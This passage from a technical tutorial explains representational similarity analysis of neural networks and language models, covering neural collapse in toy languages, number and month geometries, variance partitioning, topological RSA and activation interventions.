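Researchers can check for dominant units by calculating how much each unit contributes to the variation in distances, then repeating the analysis with standardised activations. If one or two units account for most of the variation and the ranking of the targets changes after standardisation, the original ranking mostly reflected those units.

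### Emphasis and use

A high score for a target is evidence that the differences it describes, or others that covary with them, account for much of the variation in the distances between these stimuli in this layer. Neither a high nor a low score establishes whether the network uses the named feature.

Emphasis is still worth measuring. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a network's activations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. A later stage of learning may therefore pick up whatever the representation emphasises. Emphasis also affects the results of other analysis tools. When the researchers reduced the activations to the two directions with the most variance, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one,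 and it remained at chance until they kept at least four directions.

To claim that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the representation and see what happens to the output, as in the experiment that reversed the network's answers. But they can only test features they already suspect, and they often find those with methods that favour high-variance features. In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from behaviour, by listing everything the system can do and checking whether the features found so far account for all of it. In their small network, this would quickly reveal that a feature was missing, because the easy feature can't explain how the network answers the odd-or-even question.

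A distance-based analysis could also miss everything the system computes. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. The intermediate results contain all the information the calculation needs, but the encryption hides any resemblance between similar inputs. Such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, and nobody has suggested that trained networks work this way. The example shows only that a system can compute with a feature that has no visible effect on its geometry.

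## Rival targets tested on language models

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) invented three toy languages whose relevant features they knew in advance, as Lampinen and colleagues did with their artificial tasks. They trained small transformers on these languages and tracked how well two rival targets fit throughout training.

One target, a simplex, comes from the theory of neural collapse, a pattern in classifiers that Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. If training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors, its representations of all inputs with the same label tend to merge into one point, and the points for different labels end up equally far apart. The theory predicts this geometry when all labels are equally common and each input has only one label.

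Language models learn by predicting the next word. A passage of several hundred words almost never occurs twice in the training data, so nearly every long passage has a single next word, much like a single label. If the theory applied, passages with different next words would be equally far apart, whatever they mean. But language models represent similar passages similarly, and Zhao and colleagues wanted to know how this structure arises.

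### Three toy languages

In the first language, each input consists of a unique ID number, a shade and a kind of shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The correct output is a label for the colour and shape, here "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight labels, as in the earlier example. The inputs contain three shades of red but never "red" itself, and the labels carry no information that "red circle" and "red square" have anything in common.

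Sentences in the second language have a subject, a verb and an object, with up to three adjectives before each noun. Subjects and verbs each fall into ten classes, and together they determine the class of the object, which the network has to predict. A few verb classes are very common and most are rare, as with words in natural languages.

In the third language, brackets mark the branches of a tree. The last word must belong to the same category as the closest earlier word that "c-commands" it. Roughly, one word c-commands another if the node directly above the first word is also above the second. Linguists use this relation to explain, for example, which noun a pronoun can refer to. The network can't find the c-commanding word by counting positions, because that word's position depends on the shape of the tree.

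| | Colours and shapes | Simple sentences | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | 800 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Labels | 8 | 100 | 16 |
| Semantic target | 2, 1 or 0 shared attributes | 2, 1 or 0 shared attributes | 1 if same category, otherwise 0 |
| Label target | Simplex | SELI | Simplex |

The semantic target counts the hidden attributes that two inputs share. It is graded in the first two languages but binary in the third. The simplex target is 1 for two inputs with the same label and 0 for all other pairs. SELI generalises the simplex target to labels that are not equally common, and also depends only on the labels. Zhao and colleagues computed the inner product of the last-layer activations for every pair of training inputs and used Pearson's correlation to compare these products with each target.

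In all three languages, the semantic fit rose early and then fell, while the label fit grew later. In the first language, the semantic correlation came close to 1 in some models. After 30 passes through the data, the similarities clearly reflected shared colours and shapes, but after 10,000 passes they mostly distinguished same-label pairs from the rest. In the sentence language, some similarity between different labels remained at the end, probably because of the uneven frequencies. In the tree language, the semantic fit peaked later, and the categories were still faintly visible at the end of training.

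A network with few dimensions might group inputs by attribute because it can't place all the labels at equal distances. Eight equally distant points need seven dimensions, but two colours and four shapes need only four. Zhao and colleagues therefore varied the width of the first-language models from 4 to 64 units and their depth from 1 to 8 layers. The largest models reached both the highest semantic fit early and the highest simplex fit at the end, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the semantic phase. Width mattered more than depth in the other two languages. In the tree language, models with 8 or 16 units kept more of the semantic structure than wider ones. The 8-unit models could not represent 16 equally distant points, which need 15 dimensions.

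### Two targets that correlate at 5/7

The two curves for the first language are harder to interpret than they look because the targets overlap. With 100 inputs per label, the pairs divide as follows.

| What two inputs share | Proportion of pairs | Semantic target | Simplex target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape (same label) | 1/8 | 2 | 1 |
| Colour only | 3/8 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape only | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
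| Neither | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |

The semantic target has a mean of 3/4 and a variance of 7/16, and the simplex target has a mean of 1/8 and a variance of 7/64. Their covariance is 2/8 − (3/4 × 1/8) = 5/32, so their correlation is

(5/32) / √(7/16 × 7/64) = (5/32) / (7/32) = 5/7 ≈ 0.71

This counts each input's pairing with itself, but leaving those pairs out only changes the result from 0.714 to 0.713.

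A network with a perfect semantic geometry therefore scores 0.71 on the simplex target before any collapse has happened. As its semantic score rises towards 1, its simplex score must rise to about 0.71, so the early rise in the simplex curve is not evidence that collapse has begun. A fully collapsed network also scores 0.71 on the semantic target, even though it no longer represents the shared attributes.

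The next table shows the cases between these extremes in a network without noise. The first column gives the similarity of two inputs that share both attributes, one attribute or neither.

| Similarity (both, one, neither) | Semantic score | Simplex score |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 12, 1, 0 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

The curves can show that the geometry changed and in which direction. A semantic score near 1 rules out a simplex, and a simplex score near 1 means differences between labels outweigh everything else. But the point where the curves cross has no special meaning. Inputs that share one attribute are still clearly more similar than inputs that share none in the second row, where the scores are equal, and they are still more similar in the third row, where the simplex score is almost perfect.

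Intermediate semantic scores are ambiguous too. A network that encoded only colour, and so couldn't do the task, would score 0.76 on the semantic target and 0.38 on the simplex.

The overlap between the semantic and simplex targets also differs between languages, so the languages' curves aren't directly comparable. With ten equally common classes of subject and verb, the two targets for the second language would correlate at 0.43. If the 16 labels of the third language formed four equal categories, the correlation would be 0.45.

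### Leaving out pairs with the same label

The overlap comes from the same-label pairs, which get the highest value in both targets. Removing them to reduce the overlap leaves the simplex target with a 0 for every remaining pair. Pearson's r is then undefined because the target has zero variance, and tau-a and rho-a would be 0 for any network because all the predictions are tied. SELI is an exception because its values for different labels can vary with label frequency. The simplex hypothesis still predicts that the remaining pairs' similarities don't depend on shared attributes, but a correlation with the simplex target can't test this.

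Zhao and colleagues tested it with the semantic target instead. They removed all same-label pairs and computed two measures:

- the semantic correlation over the remaining pairs;
- the average similarity of pairs that share at least one attribute, minus the average similarity of pairs that share none.

Both measures rose early in training and declined later, especially in the larger models. This is better evidence than the original curves, because merging inputs with the same label can't produce the early rise. The decline also shows that shared attributes came to account for less of the similarity between inputs with different labels.

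Each measure has a weakness. In a network without noise, the correlation stays at 1 in the first three rows of the table above, however small the effect of a shared attribute is relative to that of a shared label. It falls only when other variation hides that effect. The difference in averages changes with the size of the effect, but also with the length of the activation vectors.

Zhao and colleagues also used two standard measures of neural collapse. The first, the spread of inputs within each label, fell sharply. The second measures how far the arrangement of the label averages is from a perfect simplex, where it equals 0. It also generally fell, most strongly in the larger models. But like the correlation, it doesn't fully separate a simplex from a semantic geometry. A perfect semantic geometry in the first language would give a value of about 0.76, because the arrangement of its label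 averages would still have a cosine similarity of 5/7 with the simplex.

The result also depends on the layer. The simplex fit was generally strongest in the last layers. In the first language, earlier and intermediate layers could keep the attribute structure while the last layer was losing it. A researcher who analysed only the last layer of a fully trained model might conclude that the network had discarded the attributes.

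### A simpler model with two theorems

To see why the semantic geometry comes first, Zhao and colleagues studied a model without attention or multiple layers. It assigns a vector to each token, sums the vectors of an input's tokens, rescales the sum to length 1 and passes it to a classifier. For the theorems, they fixed the classifier's label vectors in a simplex, and each input contained its colour and shape directly instead of a shade or variant.

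The first theorem describes a single step of training. It assumes that the model initially gives all labels about the same probability, that the summed vectors have similar lengths, and that they hardly point towards their correct labels. The step then moves an input with label c approximately in the direction

w(c) + m Σ s(c, c′) w(c′)

where w(c) is the classifier's vector for label c, m is the number of inputs per label, s(c, c′) is the number of attributes that labels c and c′ share, and the sum runs over all labels c′.

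When m = 100, the step pulls a red circle towards "red circle" with a weight of 201, towards "red square", "red triangle", "red star" and "blue circle" with a weight of 100 each, and not at all towards the other three labels. Training on a red input adjusts the vector for "red", which moves every other red input too. Inputs that share attributes therefore move in similar directions, although their labels are unrelated.

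This step creates similarities that give a shared colour about twice the weight of a shared shape, because each colour occurs in half the inputs and each shape in a quarter. They therefore don't match the semantic target exactly, but their correlation with it would be 0.95.

According to the second theorem, the geometry is exactly a simplex if training ends at the best possible solution. Each input has its own ID, so the model can adjust that input's position independently of the others, and the best position is always in the direction of its label's vector. Without the rescaling to length 1, the attribute structure would remain even at the end of training.

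The theorems cover the first step and the final state but not the time in between, and the second theorem assumes that training succeeds. In simulations on both the full first language and a reduced version with 40 inputs, the semantic fit rose and then fell, as it had in the transformers. Training the classifier as well mainly delayed the transition.

It is unclear whether large language models ever reach the late phase. The toy models trained on the same data 10,000 times, while language models usually train on most of their data only once. Real text also contains short contexts that recur with different next words, which could help a model learn semantic structure in another way. Zhao and colleagues leave both questions to future work.

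### Five reference geometries

Nobody can write down the true similarity of thousands of English nouns, so researchers who study real language models often compare them with other measured geometries. *From Associations to Activations* did this for eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 nouns. Two of its five references came from each model's own behaviour:

- **Forced choice.** The model saw a cue word and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to the cue. Over 313 trials per cue, every other noun appeared once as a candidate.
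- **Free association.** The model produced five associations for a cue, in 126 separate runs.

Cues counted as similar if they had similar patterns of responses. The other references were FastText, BERT, and a consensus that averaged the hidden-state similarities of the seven other models. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each reference and the hidden states, averaged across models, layers and activation extraction methods. It also shows how many of a word's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states were among its five nearest in the reference.

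| Reference | Mean correlation | Shared nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models | 0.74 | 51% |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 20% |
| FastText | 0.20 | 15% |
| Free association | 0.18 | 18% |
| BERT | 0.11 | 16% |

The consensus scores well above the other targets, but it is more a kind of noise ceiling than a rival hypothesis. It is calculated much like the ceiling's lower bound, with other models in place of other subjects. Forced choice does well by comparison, reaching 58% of the consensus score using only the words the model picked.

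Both comparisons used the same hidden states, so the hidden states can't explain the gap between forced choice and free association. A likely reason is that the free-association data are noisier, because the responses are scattered over thousands of words and two cues often have few in common. Compressing the data to fewer dimensions improved the free-association fit, as one would expect if noise was the problem, but hardly changed the forced-choice fit. Forced-choice data also contain more information about the individual model. Given a word's similarities, a classifier could identify which of the eight models had produced them with 99.96% accuracy for forced choice and 58.7% for free association, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

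The lower ranks depend on the measure. BERT has by far the lowest correlation but is level with FastText on nearest neighbours, where free association almost matches forced choice despite its lower correlation. A correlation over all pairs mostly reflects the similarities a reference gives to unrelated words, because nearly all pairs of nouns are unrelated.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that similarity results can change considerably with the choice of layer and the way an item is represented. The same was true in this study, where the researchers either averaged a word's activations over 50 sentences from the web or took them from a single prompt, which was either a question about the word's meaning or the instructions for one of the two behavioural tasks.

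| Extraction | Consensus | Forced choice | FastText | Free association | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sentences | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Single prompts | 0.79–0.80 | 0.43–0.46 | 0.21 | 0.18–0.20 | 0.12 |

The references ranked in the same order across extraction methods, but their scores changed. For individual models, the forced-choice score ranged from 0.08 (Qwen2.5-7B with 50 sentences) to 0.55 (Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice prompt). The forced-choice fit also peaked at different depths, about 30% of the way through the network with single prompts and about 72% with 50 sentences. A claim that meaning is strongest in the early or late layers would therefore depend on the extraction method.

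The references also overlap. When the researchers predicted the similarities of new words, the three non-behavioural references explained 56.9% of the variance, and adding the two behavioural ones raised this only to 58.7%.

### Numbers as quantities and as strings

A language model may treat 911 as a quantity or just as a sequence of digits, and researchers can write a target for each reading. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) compared two such targets. The string target is the edit distance, the smallest number of digits one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. The numerical target is based on logarithms and, for positive numbers, is practically the same as 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The two targets can order pairs of numbers in opposite ways. For example, 785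 is one edit from 685 and two edits from 791, but its numerical distance to 685 is 0.13 and to 791 is less than 0.01.

This study measured similarity using the models' answers rather than their activations. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. In some runs, the numbers appeared in the prompt in the form int(785), which marks an integer in programming languages, or str(785), which marks a string. The table shows the share of variance in the ratings that the targets explained, averaged over the six models.

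| Prompt | Numerical target | String target | Both | Gain from adding the string target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Marked as integer | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Marked as string | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The numerical target fits best in every row, but the last column shows that it isn't enough by itself. Even when the prompt marked the numbers as integers, their spelling affected the ratings. The form of the numerical target also matters, since using raw differences instead of logarithmic ones lowered the combined fit for plain numbers from 0.73 to 0.57.

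The averages don't show how much the models differed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the numerical target explained 0.78 of the variance and the string target 0.11, but for GPT-4o the figures were 0.43 and 0.36. When the prompt gave the numbers in base 4, the string target explained more of the variance than the numerical target for both models. Marjieh and colleagues report confidence intervals, such as 0.725 to 0.726 for the combined fit, that are probably too narrow because they resampled pairs of numbers as if the pairs were independent.

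To test whether the confusion affects decisions, the researchers asked the models to choose the test tube whose concentration was closest to a required value, for example 685 or 791 parts per million when 785 was required. GPT-4o chose the wrong tube in only 0.02% of cases with three-digit numbers, although the string target had fitted its ratings almost as well as the numerical one. Llama-3.1-70B was wrong in 11.4% of cases, although its ratings had looked far more numerical than GPT-4o's. A target's fit to a model's similarity ratings may therefore be a poor guide to how the model compares numbers in another task.

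Marjieh and colleagues also had access to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one linear probe on them to predict the numerical distance between two numbers and another to predict the edit distance. The numerical probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The edit-distance probe's predictions correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance. The activations therefore contain information about both distances, but this does not show which one dominates the geometry, because a probe can pick out a weak signal.

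Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, applied RSA directly to the hidden states, using 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B, a logarithmic target had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the measured distances, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for a linear one. The logarithmic target also fit better than the linear one in every layer tested in the second half of Mistral-7B. When Cacioli separated the contributions of magnitude and number of digits, magnitude accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance and digit count for 8% to 15%.

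Cacioli treats this as part of an answer to the finding that models mix numbers with strings. But digit count is a much coarser target than edit distance. Digit count makes 785 and 685 no more alike than 785 and 112, since all three have three digits. The result therefore shows that magnitude matters more than length, but not that it matters more than spelling.

The logarithmic target does much worse over a narrower range. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* tested six models on several sets of numbers. It compared the logarithmic target with a boundary target, which adds 1 to the logarithmic distance when two numbers lie on opposite sides of a supposed boundary.

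| Numbers | Supposed boundary | Lead of the boundary target, by model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 20 | 10 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| 70 to 130 | 100 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 11 to 19 | 15 | Negative in all six |
| 130 to 170 | 150 | 0.01 to 0.04 |

The logarithmic target's best score in each model was between 0.60 and 0.93 for the numbers from 4 to 20, but only between 0.14 and 0.44 for those from 70 to 130. A researcher who had tested only the first range, which is wider on a logarithmic scale, would have thought that magnitude explained nearly everything.

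The controls at 15 and 150 make it unlikely that the boundary target scores higher just because it has an extra term. The target also makes a strict prediction. Within the range from 4 to 20, the logarithmic distance between two numbers on the same side of 10 is at most 0.81 (between 4 and 9), while any pair on opposite sides gets more than 1, so 9 and 10 should be further apart than 4 and 9. Because the study used Spearman's correlation, adding 2 or 100 instead of 1 would have given the same score, so the result can't show how large the step at the boundary is.

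Edit distance predicts a similar pattern. Among the numbers from 4 to 20, most pairs on the same side of 10 are one edit apart, and most pairs on opposite sides are two apart. Over all 136 pairs, edit distance correlates at 0.78 with a binary target for the number of digits. It also predicts a step at 100, since 95 and 100 are three edits apart but 100 and 105 are only one apart. It predicts no boundary at 15, because the numbers from 11 to 19 are all one edit from each other. Neither of Cacioli's studies included edit distance as a target, so the step at 10 could reflect the number of digits or a more general sensitivity to spelling.

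## Designing a test that separates rival geometries

The number studies could not easily distinguish digit count from spelling because the two targets overlap so much. Handwritten targets depend only on the hypotheses and the list of stimuli, so researchers can find such overlaps before measuring any activations.

### Correlating the targets first

Suppose one hypothesis places the twelve months along a line from January to December, and another places them around a circle. The line target is the difference between two months' positions in the year. The circle target is the number of steps between them by the shorter route. January and April are 3 apart on both targets, but January and December are 11 apart on the line and 1 apart on the circle.

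Over the 66 pairs of months, the line target has a variance of 7.22, the circle target has a variance of 2.56, and their covariance is 2.27. Their correlation is therefore

2.27 / √(7.22 × 2.56) ≈ 0.53

The wrong target would also get this Pearson score if the other were exactly true and the data had no noise, as with the 5/7 for shared attributes and labels. With a true noise ceiling of 0.50, the true target should score about 0.50 and the wrong one about 0.26.

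| Stimuli | Pairs | Pairs on which the targets differ | Correlation between targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve months | 66 | 15 | 0.53 |
| January to July | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| January, February, June, July, November, December | 15 | 4 | 0.03 |

The two targets differ only for months more than six apart. For those 15 pairs, the circle distance is 12 minus the line distance, so the further apart two months are on the line, the closer they are on the circle. For example, December is further from January than from May on the line, but nearer to January on the circle.

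No two months from January to July are more than six apart, so the linear and circular targets are identical and no data could separate them. Measuring straight-line distances through activation space hardly helps. The distance across a circle grows more slowly than the number of steps around it, but this lowers the correlation between the line and the circle only from 1 to 0.98, and an arc that never closes would predict exactly the same distances as the circle. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) test seven shapes on dates and other expressions of time in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, including a circle and a half-circle. A study limited to the first seven months could not distinguish those two shapes.

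A check of whether rival target geometries can be told apart should use the same distance measure and comparator as the planned analysis. If the targets have fitted weights, correlating them with equal weights isn't enough, because fitting may make one target resemble the other. The researcher can instead simulate data from each hypothesis and see how well the other hypothesis fits the data.

### Choosing stimuli on which the targets disagree

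The six months in the last row of the table nearly remove the overlap between the line and circle targets. January and December are far apart on the line but adjacent on the circle, while June and July are far from both ends of the year on either one. If the months form a circle, the line target would score about 0.03 on this set.

A small set gives less precise estimates, though. If all distances are equally noisy and the researcher regresses them on both targets, the standard errors of the weights are about one and a half times as large with six months as with twelve, because there are only 15 pairs instead of 66. In a scanner, the researcher could roughly make up the difference by repeating each of the six months twice as often. With a language model, extra stimuli take very little compute, so it makes sense to use all twelve months and look closely at the 15 pairs on which the targets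 disagree.

A researcher could use only three-digit numbers. The digit-count target would then predict the same distance for every pair, so digit count couldn't explain any remaining effect of edit distance.

Researchers who can't construct their stimuli can search for a suitable set. In *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018) asked whether people and their brains group scenes by what one can do there, by the objects they contain, or by visual features. They had three targets for a large collection of photographs, two from online workers' labels for actions and objects and one from a late layer of AlexNet. These properties overlap in ordinary photographs, since places for cooking tend to contain stoves and look alike.

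The researchers drew 10,000 random sets of 30 scene categories and noted the lowest correlations among the targets. They then kept drawing until they found a set with lower correlations than any of the 10,000. A third of the categories had to be indoor, a third urban and a third natural. In the final set, the correlations between targets were only 0.23 to 0.26.

### Entering the rivals together

Some overlap usually remains, so the analysis has to account for it. A partial correlation measures how well one target fits after removing what a rival can predict from both the target and the data. If d is the measured RDM and A and B are the targets, the partial correlation for A is

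[r(d, A) − r(d, B) × r(A, B)] / √{[1 − r(d, B)²] × [1 − r(A, B)²]}

Suppose the circle target scores 0.60 on the twelve months and the line target scores 0.40. Controlling for the other target, the partial correlation is 0.50 for the circle and 0.12 for the line, so most of the line's score came from its resemblance to the circle.

Multiple regression answers a related question by fitting a weight for each target, as in the example of the coloured shapes. Variance partitioning compares how much variance (R²) several such regressions explain. With two targets, the parts are:

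- unique to A: R²(A and B) − R²(B)
- unique to B: R²(A and B) − R²(A)
- shared: R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B)

For the months, the two targets together explain 0.37 of the variance. Of this, 0.21 is unique to the circle, 0.01 is unique to the line and 0.15 is shared.

The shared part comes from predictions that both targets make, for example that January is closer to February than to June. A layer could satisfy that prediction by arranging the months in either a circle or a line. Assigning the 0.15 to the circle because its unique part is larger would assume the conclusion. The researcher can say that adding the line target hardly improves the fit, so there is little evidence for the line. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the shared part more precise but could not show how to divide it between the two targets.

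"Shared variance" can be negative, which the usual diagram of overlapping circles can't show. In the coloured-shapes example, colour alone explains 0.945 of the variance and shape alone explains 0.016, but together they explain all of it, so the shared part is −0.04.

Groen and colleagues ran seven regressions: one for each target, one for each pair of targets and one for all three. They applied each regression to similarity judgments from 20 people, who arranged the photographs on a screen, and to brain scans of the same people. The table also includes judgments from an earlier study of 311 categories, shown for the full set and for the 30 selected categories alone. Each column divides the variance that the three targets explain together. PPA and OPA are the parahippocampal and occipital place areas, brain regions that respond strongly to scenes.

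| | Earlier judgments, 311 categories | Earlier judgments, 30 categories | New judgments | PPA | OPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique to actions | 45.2% | 42.8% | 37.6% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Unique to network features | 7.1% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 71.1% | 68.9% |
| Unique to objects | 0.3% | 0.003% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Shared by two or three targets | 47.4% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 23.3% | 26.2% |

Each of the three targets correlated significantly with the PPA's responses when tested alone, but only the network features did after controlling for the other two. A researcher who tested only the action target would have reported that the PPA represents what people can do in a scene. People's judgments did depend on actions, so they seem to use information that these two regions don't emphasise. In a second experiment, eight people silently named each scene in the scanner, and the network features again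 fit best. This makes it less likely that inattention to the scenes explains the original result.

The first two columns come from the same earlier judgments, but the unique share of the network features is four times as large for the selected categories, largely because less of the variance is shared. A unique share therefore depends on the stimuli as well as the brain, and comparing such shares between studies with different stimuli can mislead.

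Entering rival targets together controls only for the rivals included. Groen and colleagues found regions outside the PPA and OPA that correlated with the action target, but most of the scenes that stood out in those regions' distances showed people doing something. These regions may respond to bodies or movement, which could produce the same correlation. A fourth target could test this.

Controlling for a rival target also gives too little protection if that target is poorly specified. Suppose a layer encodes only property A, and the researcher's target for A correlates at 0.8 with the true distances, while another target, B, correlates with them at 0.53. If the errors in the target for A are unrelated to B, then B will have a partial correlation of 0.35 with the data after controlling for the target for A, although the layer doesn't encode B. When a partial correlation is small, researchers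 should therefore try several reasonable versions of the rival target, such as linear and logarithmic ones.

### Near pairs and far pairs

A single score can hide where the agreement lies. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, introduced neighbourhood-weighted RSA to compare nearby and distant stimuli on the same scale. They rank all the distances in each RDM and then compute a weighted correlation between the ranks u and v:

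Σ W(u − ū)(v − v̄) / √[Σ W(u − ū)² × Σ W(v − v̄)²]

Here ū and v̄ are weighted means. The weight W for a pair of stimuli is 1 if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models, and 0 otherwise. If k is large enough to include all the stimuli, every weight is 1 and the result is the ordinary Spearman score.

The local and overall scores can differ widely, as in an invented example with 20 points in five classes. If two systems arrange the points within each class identically but place the classes differently, the local score is 1 and the overall score is 0.14. If they place the classes identically but shuffle the points within each class, the local score is −0.16 and the overall score is 0.93.

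Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models on 10,000 sentences from each of two collections of web text. Agreement between models averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, 0.31 over each sentence's nearest 20%, and only about 0.10 over its 50 nearest neighbours. Two models may therefore both place sentences about football far from sentences about tax, but differ in which football sentences they place closest together.

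Part of this drop may come from how the method selects pairs. A pair enters the local calculation if it is close in at least one model, so a selected pair that isn't close in model A is usually close in model B. This lowers the correlation even if the models agree equally well at every distance. A version that replaces the sharp cut-off with gradually decreasing weights showed the same pattern, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

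Wu and Khosla also selected sentences by their linguistic properties instead of their distances, and the drop in agreement mostly disappeared. Agreement was 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning and 0.44 among sentences that differed only in the people or things they mentioned, compared with 0.48 across unrelated sentences. Only sentences with the same grammatical form but different content showed a clear drop, to 0.33.

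With a handwritten target, researchers can avoid the selection problem by choosing pairs according to the target's values. For the months, they could score only the pairs at most three steps apart on the circle. They then have to estimate the noise ceiling from the same pairs, as with held-out stimuli.

### Testing a shape instead of exact distances

Someone who thinks the months form a ring may not care whether the ring is perfectly round. Bending or stretching it changes many distances and can lower the circle target's score, although December would still connect to January. Lin and Kriegeskorte, in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, developed topological RSA for hypotheses of this kind. They transform every distance d with a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u:

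- 0, if d is at most l
- (d − l) / (u − l), if d is between l and u
- 1, if d is at least u

Applying a lower and an upper threshold to the distances ignores differences among very small distances, which may be noise, and among very large ones, which may vary between individuals without affecting what the system computes. Bringing the thresholds close together leaves little more than which stimuli are neighbours.

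Lin and Kriegeskorte also use the transformed distances to build a network of stimuli, linking only those closer than u, and measure the shortest path between each pair. If u is just large enough to link neighbouring months, the path from January to December is one step on a ring and eleven on a line. Bending the ring hardly changes these path lengths.

One illustration of the method uses 40 points along a figure of eight. In one version, the curve crosses itself in the middle, and in the other, the two strands pass close by without touching. The ordinary RDMs of the two versions are almost the same, but path lengths along the curve differ for many pairs of points because the crossing provides a shortcut.

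On real data, topological RSA was about as accurate as ordinary RSA. Lin and Kriegeskorte used scans of 24 people viewing 62 images to identify which of eight brain regions a set of responses came from. Transforms that emphasised topology did not differ significantly in accuracy from those that kept most of the geometry (p = 0.43). In *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, Lin (2023) argues that hypotheses about topology require this kind of analysis, while hypotheses about geometry may benefit from it.

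The choice of thresholds matters because a single link can decide the result. If noise raises the distance between December and January slightly above u, the path between them goes from one step to eleven, and the ring becomes a line. Researchers should therefore report results for a range of thresholds and use a bootstrap to see how often the link remains.

Tiblias and colleagues instead fit a linear projection from a layer to a hypothetical shape and measure how far the distances between held-out points deviate from that shape. This can detect a ring in a small part of the activation space even when other features dominate the overall distances and ordinary RSA gives a low score. They warn that scores for rival shapes are often close, and they add significance tests over repeated splits of the data. They mostly project to three dimensions, which is enough to represent a circle but not twelve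 months that are all equally far apart, although they report similar results with more dimensions.

### Changing the inputs

Even with well-chosen stimuli, a fit is still a correlation. Researchers can also change one property of the inputs and check whether the geometry changes as the hypothesis predicts. If the numbers 9 and 10 lie far apart because 10 has more digits, writing them as "nine" and "ten" should bring them closer, but if the distance reflects their values, it should change little.

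Wu and Khosla's counterfactual RSA applies this idea to the agreement between two models. Model A's RDM contains the distances between the original sentences, while model B's contains the distance from each original sentence to the altered version of every other sentence. If the alteration doesn't affect what the models have in common, their agreement score stays the same.

They tested 750 pairs of sentences for each of four kinds of change. Swapping roles ("The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president"), changing the syntax, or reversing the order of two sentences barely affected the score. Changing the logic, as from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18.

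In a separate experiment, giving one model paraphrases lowered the score only from 0.47 to 0.44, while giving it the same words in random order lowered the score to 0.22. The similarity between the models therefore depends on more than which words occur.

Another possible explanation for the large effect of logic is the change in wording. The logical change replaces "nobody" with "a person", while swapping roles keeps all the words. Wu and Khosla found that the effect of logic was smallest in the first layer and grew through the middle of the network, which suggests that wording doesn't fully explain it. They acknowledge that each alteration may change several properties at once.

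The small effects are also ambiguous. A sentence about a president advising a doctor is far from one about a bicycle, and it would still be far if the doctor advised the president. Swapping the roles may change the distances too little to alter their order, even if both models represent the roles clearly. To test for roles, researchers would need many sentences with the same people and verbs, so that roles account for more of the variation.

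### Changing the activations

Changing the inputs shows what affects the geometry. To find out whether a model uses that geometry, researchers have to intervene on the activations, as Lampinen and colleagues did with their small networks.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the days of the week and the months form circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The researchers also gave several models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would give. A circular target could therefore fit GPT-2's activations well even though the model can't use its circle to answer these questions.

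In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers located the plane that contained the circle and moved the activation for the stated day to another day's position. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all questions, so that only the position in the plane identified the day. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire activation. The plane therefore carries information that the model uses, which a correlation between RDMs could not show.

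Any arrangement with a distinct position for each day could pass the same test, so the experiment does not show that the model calculates by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) investigated the calculation itself in Llama-3.1-8B. If the model worked around a circle of twelve, "one month after August" and "eleven months after October" would both give the internal result September. If it used ordinary addition, the results would be 9 and 21, which the model would then convert to months.

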